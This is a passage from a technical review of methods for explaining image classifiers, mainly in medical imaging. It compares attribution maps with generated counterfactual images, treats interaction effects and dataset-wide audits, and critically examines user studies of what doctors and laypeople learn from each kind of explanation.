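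An invertible network can represent every image exactly, so a counterfactual can change any feature. Its Jacobian J is square and invertible, so it removes no part of the classifier's gradient ∇f, but it can still mix features. Suppose the first latent number changes both pixels equally and the second changes only the second pixel, so that J has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix is invertible. But if the classifier responds only to the first pixel, with ∇f = (1, 0), then Jᵀ∇f = (1, 0) and the image changes by λ(1, 1). The second pixel changes as much as the first, even though the classifier ignores it. Sixt and colleagues avoided a second model by explaining a classifier that was itself invertible, but few classifiers are invertible.

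Diffusion models can also run in reverse, from a photograph to noise and back, but they are only approximately invertible. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, note that the reversal is exact only if the network estimates the noise perfectly and the attributes stay the same, but a counterfactual always changes something. They also describe a trade-off between making the requested change faithfully and preserving what is particular to the original image. Stronger guidance helps with the change but increases the risk of the kind of amplification that Xia and colleagues found.

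Researchers can also report how much the classifier's score changes when the generator redraws the input. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers of time series such as heart recordings. Its method describes each section of a recording by features such as height and width, and a generator redraws the section from them. The paper always reports the residual, which is the classifier's score for the actual recording minus its average score for redrawn versions that keep all the features. For an autoencoder of X-rays, the equivalent is f(x) − f(D(E(x))), which Cohen and colleagues measured by comparing predictions before and after reconstruction. It takes one extra run of the autoencoder and the classifier, and would be easy to report with every counterfactual. A large residual is a clear warning, but a small one is less informative, because two errors in the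 reconstruction can cancel out and the generator may still later change features that the classifier ignores.

Using several generators would help identify the quirks of any one of them. If the heart gets narrower with an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model, but the pacemaker disappears with only one, the disappearance probably has more to do with that generator than with the classifier. Menadjiev and colleagues designed *GRAIL* so that users can replace its generator without changing the rest of the method. Cohen and colleagues compared several classifiers using one autoencoder, which helps less here because any changes the explanations shared could have come from the classifiers or from the autoencoder.

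Several generators can also agree and be wrong, because they usually learn from the same images. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts often appear together in those images, all of the generators may learn to change them together. Separating the two would require X-rays in which only one differs, or an edit that changes only one. Jeanneret and colleagues could ask a person to frown while everything else in the photograph stayed the same, but a patient can't change the width of their heart on request.

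## Features spread across the image and features that act together

Both kinds of explanation are easiest to read when a classifier relies on one thing in one place, such as a chest tube or a copyright tag. Features that don't fit this pattern often go by the name "global", but the word covers three different things:

- A feature can extend across the image, like its overall colour, its texture, the size of an organ or a relation between distant parts.
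- Several features can have an effect only in combination.
- A classifier can use the same feature across a whole dataset, and not just in one image.

A pacemaker is small and has a clear location, so it can be global only in the last sense, which applies if the classifier responds to it in thousands of X-rays. The table shows how well each kind of explanation works in each case.

| Explanation | Feature that extends across the image | Features that act jointly | Feature used across a dataset |
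|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Shows where it is, but not what it is | Usually divides the joint effect between them | Covers one image at a time |
| One counterfactual with several changes | Shows it, if the generator can draw it | Shows only the total effect | Covers one image at a time |
| Counterfactuals that change attributes separately and together | Show it, if the generator can draw it | Measure the joint effect | Give effects that one can average over many images |

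### Colour, size and overlapping features

Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of an X-ray with N pixels. The gradient is 1/N at every pixel, so the gradient map is a uniform grey. This map is faithful to the classifier, but hardly anyone would recognise that it represents brightness. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would highlight the bright ribs, just as it kept the bird visible in the randomisation test. A counterfactual would show a darker version of the same X-ray.

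*Explaining in Style* makes this objection to heat maps when the feature is size or colour. Its example is a lion and cheetah classifier that responds to eye size.

Different features can also occupy the same place. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) applied input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation to two face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose", using the same photograph. The maps for both classifiers highlighted the nose, so they did not show that the classifiers detect different features.

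The researchers then used Latent Shift to make counterfactuals for one classifier and ran the other classifier on them. They measured

relative change = (f₂(x′) − f₂(x)) / (f₁(x′) − f₁(x)),

where f₁ is the classifier the counterfactual was made for, f₂ is the other one, x is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the photograph and x′ is the counterfactual. A value of 1 means that both outputs move equally far in the same direction, 0 means that the second doesn't move, and −1 means that it moves equally far in the opposite direction. Averaged over many photographs, the value was −0.86 for counterfactuals that lowered the "pointy nose" output and −0.42 for those that lowered the "big nose" output. If the output for "pointy nose" falls by 0.6, for example, the output for "big nose" rises by about 0.5.

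The comparison of the maps uses a single photograph, and the two classifiers share every layer except the last, which probably makes their maps more alike. Displaying absolute values may also make the maps look more alike. If two pixels on the nose have gradients of 2 and 1 for one classifier and −2 and −1 for the other, both classifiers get the same absolute values, although they respond in opposite ways. A map with signs would show the difference, but only as whether each pixel should get brighter or darker, and few people could tell from this that the nose would look less pointy.

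The counterfactuals also depend on how well the autoencoder separates features. If it can't make a nose less pointy without also making it bigger, some of the −0.86 comes from the autoencoder.

### Why a sum of patch scores misses relations

Some researchers avoid the question of whether a map is faithful by building the map into the classifier. Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017), in *PatchNet*, trained a small network q to score one patch at a time. The classifier's output is the average over all n patches:

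P = (1/n) Σ q(patch j).

The patch scores faithfully explain the classifier's output because it uses nothing else. But this kind of classifier can't learn certain relations between distant parts of an image.

Suppose each lung in an X-ray is either clear or cloudy, and the sign of disease is that the two lungs differ. Let s be the total score of the patches in the left lung and t the total for the right. The two X-rays with matching lungs score

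s(clear) + t(clear) and s(cloudy) + t(cloudy),

and the two with different lungs score

s(clear) + t(cloudy) and s(cloudy) + t(clear).

The two X-rays with different lungs have the same total score as the two with matching lungs, whatever the patch scores are, so the first two can't both score above a threshold while the other two score below it. This holds even if each position in the image has its own scoring rule. PatchNet uses the same rule everywhere, so if its patches don't overlap, shuffling them doesn't change an X-ray's score either.

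Some features that extend across the image are still sums of separate contributions. Average brightness is one, and a patch model can estimate the size of a heart by counting the patches that contain heart tissue. The problem is with relations that don't break down this way.

LIME's explanations have the same limitation because they are also sums of patch scores. If a classifier compares the two lungs, LIME's explanation leaves the comparison out.

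Averaging can also cause patches with the right evidence to be outvoted. Radhakrishnan and colleagues imagine a dataset with only two images, each cut into four patches. One image is entirely black and belongs to class 0. The other has one white patch and belongs to class 1. If p₀ and p₁ are the scores for black and white patches, training minimises

−log(1 − p₀) − log((3p₀ + p₁)/4).

The best value of p₁ is 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p₀ to zero then gives 3p₀ + 1 = 3(1 − p₀), so p₀ = 1/3. The image with the white patch scores (3 × 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2, and the black one scores 1/3. With a threshold just above 1/2, the classifier assigns both images to class 0, although its map marks the white patch perfectly.

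The accuracy lost by using only small patches depends on the task. On microscope images of cell nuclei, 128 pixels wide, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reached an accuracy of 80.8% with patches 11 pixels wide and 83.2% with patches 31 pixels wide, while an ordinary convolutional network reached 90.5%. On skin lesions, patches 21 pixels wide reached 75.3% and the same kind of network reached 74.2%. But labelling every lesion benign would have scored 80.5%, because 483 of the 600 test images were benign, so this result is weak evidence that a melanoma classifier doesn't need relations between distant parts of the image.

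### AND, average and OR

Suppose an X-ray shows both a wide heart and a pacemaker, and a classifier's score is 1 with both features and 0 with neither. The classifier might require both features (AND), average them, or require only one (OR).

| Classifier | Score with both | Score with only one | Score with neither | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
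| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. A feature comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. With AND, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, which averages to 0.5. With OR, these two values are swapped, so the average is still 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores if one writes AND as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

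Yet these classifiers behave very differently. If the pacemaker disappeared from the X-ray, the score would drop to 0 with AND and stay at 1 with OR. The interaction captures the difference:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The first number in each bracket is 1 if the heart is wide, and the second is 1 if there is a pacemaker. The result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the average and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR.

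This problem arises mainly with attribution methods that have to divide a fixed total between the features. Occlusion instead gives each feature a score of 1 with AND, 0.5 with the average and 0 with OR. The score of 0 wrongly suggests that neither feature matters, as with the two wheels of the bus. ReX does better with OR because it can find both features separately.

A counterfactual that removes both features can't distinguish the three cases, because the score falls from 1 to 0 in each. Distinguishing them also requires removing each feature separately. An X-ray without the pacemaker scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the classifier. The scores for the original, the two separate edits and the joint edit give all four terms of the formula. A search for the smallest change may also provide a hint, because with AND it can stop after removing one feature, unless the generator changes both anyway.

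In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) came close to making this measurement on real images. Their method, MoPaDi, is the diffusion method that Kelly and colleagues used for comparison. They applied it to a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a biomarker in colorectal cancer, from slides of stained tissue. A counterfactual can differ from the original in stain colour as well as tissue structure, so for each counterfactual they made two hybrid images, one with the original structure and the counterfactual's stain, and one with the counterfactual's structure and the original stain.

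Žigutytė and colleagues divided the change in the logit between stain and structure as Shapley values do, and found that structure accounted for most of it. This is reassuring because a classifier that relied on the stain might fail at another hospital. However, the division assigns half of the interaction to each, so it doesn't show whether stain and structure act independently. The interaction can be calculated from the same four logits. As they acknowledge, the software that transfers the stain also may not separate it perfectly from the structure.

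### Joint edits and greedy search

StylEx can change several attributes at once when no single change flips the decision. It first tries every attribute and keeps the change with the largest effect. Then it tries each remaining attribute on top of that change, again keeps the best, and continues until the decision flips. This is called a greedy search because it takes the best next step without considering later ones. Forty attributes have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but a greedy search needs at most 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 trials.

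*Explaining in Style* demonstrates this on a leaf that a classifier labels "sick". Three changes each raised the probability of "healthy" only slightly, but together they flipped the decision. Simple addition can produce this pattern even if the three attributes don't interact. If the logit for "healthy" starts at −5 and each change adds 2, the probability rises from 0.007 to 0.05 after one change and 0.73 after all three. The paper reports that each change had a significant effect on the logit, which fits this explanation.

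Whether changes interact can therefore depend on the scale. In this example, the interaction between two of the changes is zero on the logit scale but 0.27 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.18 on the probability scale. A reported interaction means little unless the researchers specify which output they measured.

The cat and dog classifier is a more extreme case, because flipping 94% of the images took 40 changes. This shows that the evidence is spread over many attributes, but not whether their effects add or interact. The same paper argues that an arbitrary picture of a dog is a poor explanation of why an image is classified as a cat, because it changes everything. An explanation that changes 40 attributes has nearly the same problem, so it is not very informative either.

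Greedy search can fail when features matter only jointly. For example, if an X-ray has neither of the AND classifier's two features, widening the heart alone leaves the score at 0, and so does adding only a pacemaker, so the search has no basis for choosing either change. It may instead pick an irrelevant attribute that happens to raise the score slightly, and never try the two changes together. If the X-ray starts with both features, the search succeeds immediately because removing either one changes the label. A greedy search may therefore explain why one patient's X-ray was labeled "sick" but fail to find what would give a healthy patient's X-ray that label.

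AttFind can miss such features even earlier, because it selects attributes by the average effect of changing each one alone. For example, a dark spot might raise the classifier's disease score on a pale leaf but lower it on a dark leaf. Its average effect over all leaves could be close to zero, and AttFind would then rank it low or leave it out.

It is unclear how often this happens with trained classifiers. Some faces and leaves kept their original label even after ten changes, but they may have needed either a particular combination or more changes. Testing all pairs directly is practical for a list of 40 attributes, which has 780 pairs, but less practical for 5,000 style coordinates, which have about 12.5 million.

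### Interaction scores

Defenders of attribution can reply that their methods extend to pairs of features. The Shapley interaction index applies the formula for two features to every possible background of other features and takes a weighted average:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain neither i nor j. When there are only two features, S is empty and the index is 1 for AND, 0 for the average and −1 for OR.

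Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. For AND, written as x₁x₂, the first round gives feature 1 a score of x₁x₂/2. When both features equal 1, the second round splits this score into ¼ for feature 1 alone and ¼ for its interaction with feature 2. Feature 2 has the same scores, so the interaction terms add up to ½. They add up to 0 for the average and −½ for OR. The interaction terms and single-feature scores always sum to the change in output from the baseline, so completeness still holds.

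The main obstacle to measuring joint effects is the amount of computation. An X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels has about 2.1 billion pairs of pixels. Even 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and measuring each pair once, by covering one patch, the other and then both, takes 19,307 runs of the classifier. The Shapley index averages each pair over 2¹⁹⁴ sets of other patches, so in practice one has to sample those sets. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks made of linear pieces, so one has to smooth the network first, and the scores then describe the smoothed version. Joint effects of three patches are harder still to measure, because there are about 1.2 million combinations.

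Interaction scores also share the baseline problem, and they describe pairs of image regions rather than pairs of attributes. If a skin lesion classifier responds to dark pigment only when the border is uneven, both features may lie in the same patch, and no score for a pair of patches can separate them. Editing named attributes can separate them, and ten attributes give only 45 pairs to test, but the generator must be able to change each attribute without changing the others.

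Interaction scores seem the better choice for a few patches in known places, since they need no generator. Joint counterfactual edits are more promising for colour, texture and shape.

### Features a classifier uses across a dataset

A developer usually wants to know what a classifier relies on in general. Averaging attribution maps over many images can show this only if the images line up, as portraits roughly do. Maps for photographs of leaves or streets would average to a blur.

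Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, looked for a single change in latent space that flips a classifier's decision on every image. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image as a short list of numbers (typically 512) for its content and a noise image for its fine details. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs.

1. It takes one image and makes many random small changes to its list of numbers.
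2. It decodes the results, runs the classifier on them and measures how different they look from the original.
3. It trains a small network to predict both results from the list of numbers.
4. It computes the gradient of this small network, which gives the direction that best lowers the classifier's score without changing the picture much.
5. It moves other images in the same direction, and tries several step lengths for each.

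A direction found from one photograph flipped 96% to 97.5% of decisions about age and smiles on two sets of celebrity photographs. On chest X-rays, the share of decisions flipped ranged from 75% for lung lesions to 91% for lung opacity. The choice of starting image hardly mattered. Directions for age found from five different photographs flipped an average of 96.4% of decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

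A direction in the latent space can change the classifier's decisions across the whole dataset while altering different attributes in different images. One direction for age altered the skin and mouth of one woman and the upper lip of two men. Directions found from different starting photographs also changed the same face in different ways. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the upper lip matters because older men in the photographs often have moustaches. Their result shows that the classifier's decisions are easy to control from the latent space, but someone still has to work out which attributes the classifier uses.

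Changing one attribute at a time makes this easier. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to classifiers for eight medical tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. They selected attributes by the share of images in which changing the attribute moved the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute might be.

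Some of the attributes were well-known signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract and an enlarged left side of the heart. Others pointed to problems with the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and was also associated with a higher predicted probability of being female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had picked up a confounder.

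The classifier of abnormal chest X-rays responded to exposure, which affects the whole image and so would have been very hard to show on an attribution map. The panel thought this response might be because hospitals often use portable machines for their sickest patients, and the quality of those images varies more. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its results section associates darker, overexposed images with "abnormal", while the abstract refers to underexposure.

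The panel's explanations are hypotheses, and some findings contradicted its members' expectations. For example, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black, although the panel's reasoning about portable X-rays suggested the opposite. Lang and colleagues also report attributes that the experts could see changing but could not describe or explain. The method also works less well on images that are not as standardised, such as ordinary clinical photographs of skin.

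DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless skin lesions, including two from smartphone apps. Their study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, was published in a journal in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. For each classifier, they trained one generator on close-up images taken with a dermatologist's instrument and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator made pairs of counterfactuals, one that the classifier classified as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs, without knowing which image was which, and recorded every difference they saw.

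Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and most of them treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole image was. DeGrave and colleagues expect that attribution maps would have missed most of these attributes, because they overlap on the lesion or extend over the entire image.

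The researchers tested the finding about pink images without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker made the classifier DeepDerm more likely to output "benign" and another, Scanoma, more likely to output "malignant", as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is some of the best evidence that counterfactuals can reveal a feature that extends across the image, because the generator can't have caused the result. The other attributes have no such confirmation, since nobody can add hair or skin texture to a photograph as precisely as they can shift its colours.

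Neither study measured joint effects. Lang and colleagues changed each attribute separately. The image pairs in DeGrave and colleagues' study often differed in several attributes, and the dermatologists' notes don't show which of them were needed to change the decision. How often an attribute appears in the notes is also a poor measure of its importance, because it depends on what the generator tends to change and what dermatologists notice.

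Both studies needed a lot of expert time. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari's relative change uses other classifiers instead of experts, so it can check 40 attributes automatically. It also separates the attributes a classifier uses from those that are only correlated in the data. For example, the labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but counterfactuals for the "big nose" classifier did not change the output for "male" on average.

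The researchers also tried it on classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds, using a dataset where the background often reveals which it is. The relative change with a classifier of water backgrounds was 0.35 for an ordinary bird classifier and 0.25 for one trained to avoid the shortcut. The ordinary classifier ranked a random water bird above a random land bird 69% of the time, and the improved one did so 92% of the time. Relative change can mislead if the classifier used for comparison also relies on a shortcut, because both outputs may then change for the wrong reason.

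*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) takes another approach to reducing the work. It criticises StylEx for requiring a person to label every attribute by hand. Its method, DiffEx, uses a vision-language model to generate a long list of attributes that matter in a given field, and a text-to-image diffusion model to find which of them influence the classifier most. This requires no training, but it can find only attributes on the list, and a list of signs of anaemia would probably not include eyeliner.

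The most recent of these audits, by Žigutytė and colleagues, also relies on experts. In one part, three pathologists and a trainee compared 30 image sequences that changed from healthy colon tissue to tumour or the reverse. When tumours became healthy, the raters saw abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth disappear and mucus-producing cells emerge, as expected.

Using software to count cells, Žigutytė and colleagues also found that the tumour images they had made from healthy tissue contained 1.57 percentage points more epithelial cells than real tumours, and 1.27 points fewer connective tissue cells. They conclude that the model captured the abundance of epithelial cells as a key feature of tumours. But they applied the same series of edit strengths to every image, even after its classification had changed, so the surplus could also come from exaggerating the feature beyond what the change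 required. Counting the cells at the point where each image first changes class would help to distinguish these explanations.

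## What people learn from each kind of explanation

A faithful explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some researchers test what people learn by asking them to predict a classifier's output or name the features it relies on. Others ask doctors how confident they are in a decision, or how well they think they understand it. Counterfactual images often do better than attribution maps in these studies, but their largest advantage comes from a task in which the counterfactual reveals the answer.

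### Predicting a pneumonia classifier's output

For *GANterfactual*, Mertes and colleagues recruited 122 people online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person worked with one kind of explanation for a pneumonia classifier: counterfactuals, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. For each of 12 X-rays, they could move a slider that gradually turned the image into its counterfactual or into a copy with the attribution map drawn on it. They gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the classifier's, and then learned its actual diagnosis.

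The researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. This was sensible, because it kept people from predicting the classifier's decisions well just by diagnosing the patients. Someone who diagnosed all 12 correctly and assumed the classifier agreed would have predicted only six of its decisions.

People with counterfactuals predicted the decisions much better than people with LIME (*d* = 1.55) or relevance propagation (*d* = 1.47). The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.55 means that the average person with counterfactuals did better than about 94% of the people with LIME.

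However, people could see the counterfactual while making their predictions, and a counterfactual always moves away from the classifier's current decision. If the lungs get cloudier as the slider moves, the image is changing towards pneumonia, so the classifier must have labelled the original "healthy", and the reverse is true if they get clearer. Anyone who realises this can get nearly every answer right without knowing how the classifier would treat another X-ray. This works even if the counterfactual fails to flip the decision, because the direction of the change is still visible. Learning the right answer after each X-ray would also have helped people discover this method.

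The maps contain no such clue. Mertes and colleagues point out that clear and cloudy areas appear in much the same parts of the lungs, so a map highlights similar places whichever decision the classifier made. They count this difference as an advantage of counterfactuals, which do give more information about the X-ray being viewed. But people who use an explanation in practice normally know the classifier's decision already, so the useful test is whether they can predict its next one.

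*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining large vision models, reports a study designed so that explanations could not reveal the test answers. The 1,150 participants saw explanations only while training on five images, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones. In one experiment, the classifier had learned from a biased set of husky and wolf photographs, so people who relied on what they already knew about the animals would predict its output badly. A control group trained with maps unrelated to the classifier did worse than people who had no explanation. The study tested attribution maps but not counterfactuals, though the same design would work for both.

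After the 12 X-rays, Mertes and colleagues also asked people to write what the AI pays attention to when it predicts pneumonia and when it predicts healthy lungs. An answer earned one point if it mentioned cloudiness (for pneumonia) or clarity (for healthy lungs), and half a point if it mentioned contrast. People with counterfactuals again scored higher, with a *d* of 0.66 compared with LIME and 0.85 compared with relevance propagation. Those with maps often wrote about particular organs or regions, such as the spine or the abdomen. The leak affects these written answers less because knowing the classifier's 12 decisions doesn't reveal which feature it used. These smaller effects are therefore probably a better estimate of what people learned.

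But the scoring assumes that the classifier relies on cloudiness, because cloudiness defined the labels it was trained on. If the classifier also used something in the abdomen, people who mentioned the abdomen were partly right but got no points for it. A generator trained on clear and cloudy lungs would also tend to show cloudiness whether or not the classifier used it, so a person could get full marks by describing the training data. The test also favoured counterfactuals because pneumonia appears as a change in texture and the researchers deliberately exaggerated the changes. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to tasks that depend on the presence or position of objects.

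The study also suggests that trust is a poor measure of understanding. People shown LIME explanations trusted the classifier about as much as people shown counterfactuals did, although they were far worse at predicting its decisions. Mertes and colleagues note that this trust might not be justified.

### Finding known biases in Two4Two

Sixt and colleagues avoided both the leak and the uncertainty about the right answer by creating their own images. Their Two4Two dataset contains two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy, but some animals are in between and could be either. The researchers can also vary the animal's colour, posture and block shape, and the background colour.

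Sixt and colleagues built two biases into the training images. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped a classifier when leg position did not. The blocks were mostly round for clear Stretchies and mostly cubic for clear Peekies, which added no information because leg position already identified the animal. Colour and block shape occupy exactly the same pixels, and leg position is a relation between distant parts of the animal. The researchers chose these features expecting them to be hard for attribution maps and for models that score patches separately.

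A classifier may not use a bias in its training images, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and ran the classifier again. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of its decisions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently each attribute pushed the logit in one direction. Leg position scored 0.93, colour 0.75, block shape 0.31, and background and posture close to 0.

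The main study compared three kinds of explanation and collected 192 valid responses. One group of 62 people saw counterfactuals from an invertible network. Another group of 71 saw 50 ordinary images sorted into five columns by the classifier's output, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The remaining 59 saw images with highlighted regions that corresponded to concepts inside the network. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

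| Attribute | Right answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

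Overall, the counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the sorted images (p = 0.44), even though sorting images by the classifier's output requires no generator, gradients or explanation method. Counterfactuals did help people notice the leg position and the colour. The colour bias was hard to see in the sorted images because colour mattered only for ambiguous animals, and many people dismissed colour because they saw both red and blue animals of each kind. Sixt and colleagues had not planned the single-attribute comparisons in advance, but they corrected for the number of tests.

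The counterfactuals did worse on the background, because its colour changed faintly along with the animal. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a second network trained to estimate attributes from the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for leg position and 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people noticed the background change. Nine thought it was too slight to matter, but the other 12 concluded that the background was relevant. About 13 of the 62 people got the background wrong, so this faint change probably accounts for nearly all of the errors.

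These people were not entirely wrong, because changing the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. Unlike block shape, the background had no consistent effect in either direction, but people can't express this distinction in a yes-or-no answer. It is still a problem if they can't tell a faint side effect from a reason for the decision, and most other methods accidentally change far more than the background.

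Sixt and colleagues had no group with pixel attribution maps, and the regions they highlighted did not show what had contributed to the output for a particular image, so their poor result for highlighted concepts is not evidence against attribution maps. They split the activity of a middle layer into ten recurring patterns, picked the five that correlated best with the logit, and highlighted where each pattern occurred in five example images. Even these five correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34).

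Some of the difficulties might apply to attribution maps too. People expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image, and one wrote that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. An attribution map that marks the whole animal would be just as ambiguous. Still, a concept group that scored well below chance must have been misled, for instance by taking highlighted regions as proof that the background mattered. Nobody knows whether attribution maps would have misled people as badly.

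The participants were also more careful than typical users. They all held an academic degree, watched three training videos and passed comprehension tests. The researchers replaced 145 people who failed the tests or dropped out for other reasons, and later excluded another 48 because of their written answers.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, ran a similar test with programs that play Atari games. Their counterfactuals show how the screen would have to change for the program to choose a different move, for example by removing an enemy in Space Invaders. People without expertise in machine learning were better at identifying a flawed program with these pictures than with similar screens from the actual game or with no explanation. This is encouraging because the researchers knew what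 the flaw was and participants had to find it. Again, the comparison did not include attribution maps.

### Doctors' confidence and understanding

Cohen and colleagues compared counterfactuals with attribution maps, but with only two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. Judging by the initials, one of them was apparently a co-author. The two assessed 240 X-rays that the classifier had labelled as showing one of six findings, and half of these predictions were wrong. They saw each X-ray twice, once with three attribution maps and once with a Latent Shift video and its difference map. Each time they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

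With the counterfactuals, participants' confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57). An explanation that helps people find errors should lower their confidence in wrong predictions, so these results don't show that counterfactuals helped participants tell right predictions from wrong ones.

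A significant result for one group and a non-significant one for the other also doesn't show that the two groups differ. The relevant figure is how much the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions grew, which is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11 points. Each group has 240 ratings, and the changes had standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is

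√(0.95²/240 + 1.06²/240) ≈ 0.09.

A difference of 0.11 is only slightly larger than this, so it could easily be due to chance. The ratings also came from just two people, who may not be typical of radiologists. Cohen and colleagues say the scores for wrong predictions raise concerns about overconfidence, but add that some of the labels may have been incorrect.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, gives more encouraging results for two findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points when the prediction was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These were the best two results out of six, and each figure is based on only 40 ratings.

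The report also describes how a counterfactual can reveal a classifier's error. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The counterfactual video then showed the port shrinking, which made it clear that the classifier had not found a mass. An attribution map could have highlighted the port too, but a reader might have thought the classifier was responding to something behind it.

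Singla and colleagues asked their 12 radiology residents to rate their own understanding of the classifier's decisions on cardiomegaly. For each of six X-rays, the residents saw the decision first without an explanation, then with a saliency map, a CycleGAN video and the researchers' own counterfactual video in random order. Each time, they rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly".

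On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.24 with CycleGAN, 3.31 with the saliency map and 3.72 with the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the saliency map, which is the comparison that matters here. The paper instead emphasises that only the counterfactuals were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.018). The analysis also treated the 288 ratings as independent although they came from 12 people, which makes the p-values less reliable.

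The residents' comments show why self-rated understanding can mislead. In 23 responses given when no explanation was shown, residents linked a high rating to the decision being correct or assumed that the classifier reasoned as they would. One resident wrote, "I assume the AI is just measuring the width of the heart". A counterfactual that shows the heart growing confirms this assumption, so it could raise the ratings even if the classifier relied on something else.

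At the end of each case, the residents chose the explanation that had helped them most. According to the paper's text, they chose the counterfactuals in 57% of responses, but the table gives an average of 0.24. The text is probably right, because the other three options have averages of 0.05, 0.18 and 0.16, and adding 0.57 brings the total to almost 1, as it should if everyone picked one option. The mean of those four numbers is 0.24, which may have ended up in the wrong row. If so, the residents clearly preferred the counterfactuals. However, the study didn't test whether they could predict the classifier's decisions or spot its mistakes.

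Explanations can do harm when a classifier is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 medical students and doctors who read chest X-rays with the help of an AI system and either saliency maps or written explanations. The explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the AI's advice, and did harm otherwise. A convincing explanation of wrong advice is dangerous, and a realistic counterfactual may be especially convincing. The study didn't include counterfactuals, but its design would suit them because it measures whether people make better decisions rather than how confident they feel.

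### Realism is a different test

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a newer generator, a diffusion model. It added signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, to photographs of healthy retinas and removed them from photographs of diseased ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to pick out the generated image from sets of one generated image and two real photographs.

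They succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. With images from an older method that changes pixels without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time. (Experts could still recognise generated images above chance in another kind of retinal scan, which shows the retina in cross-section.)

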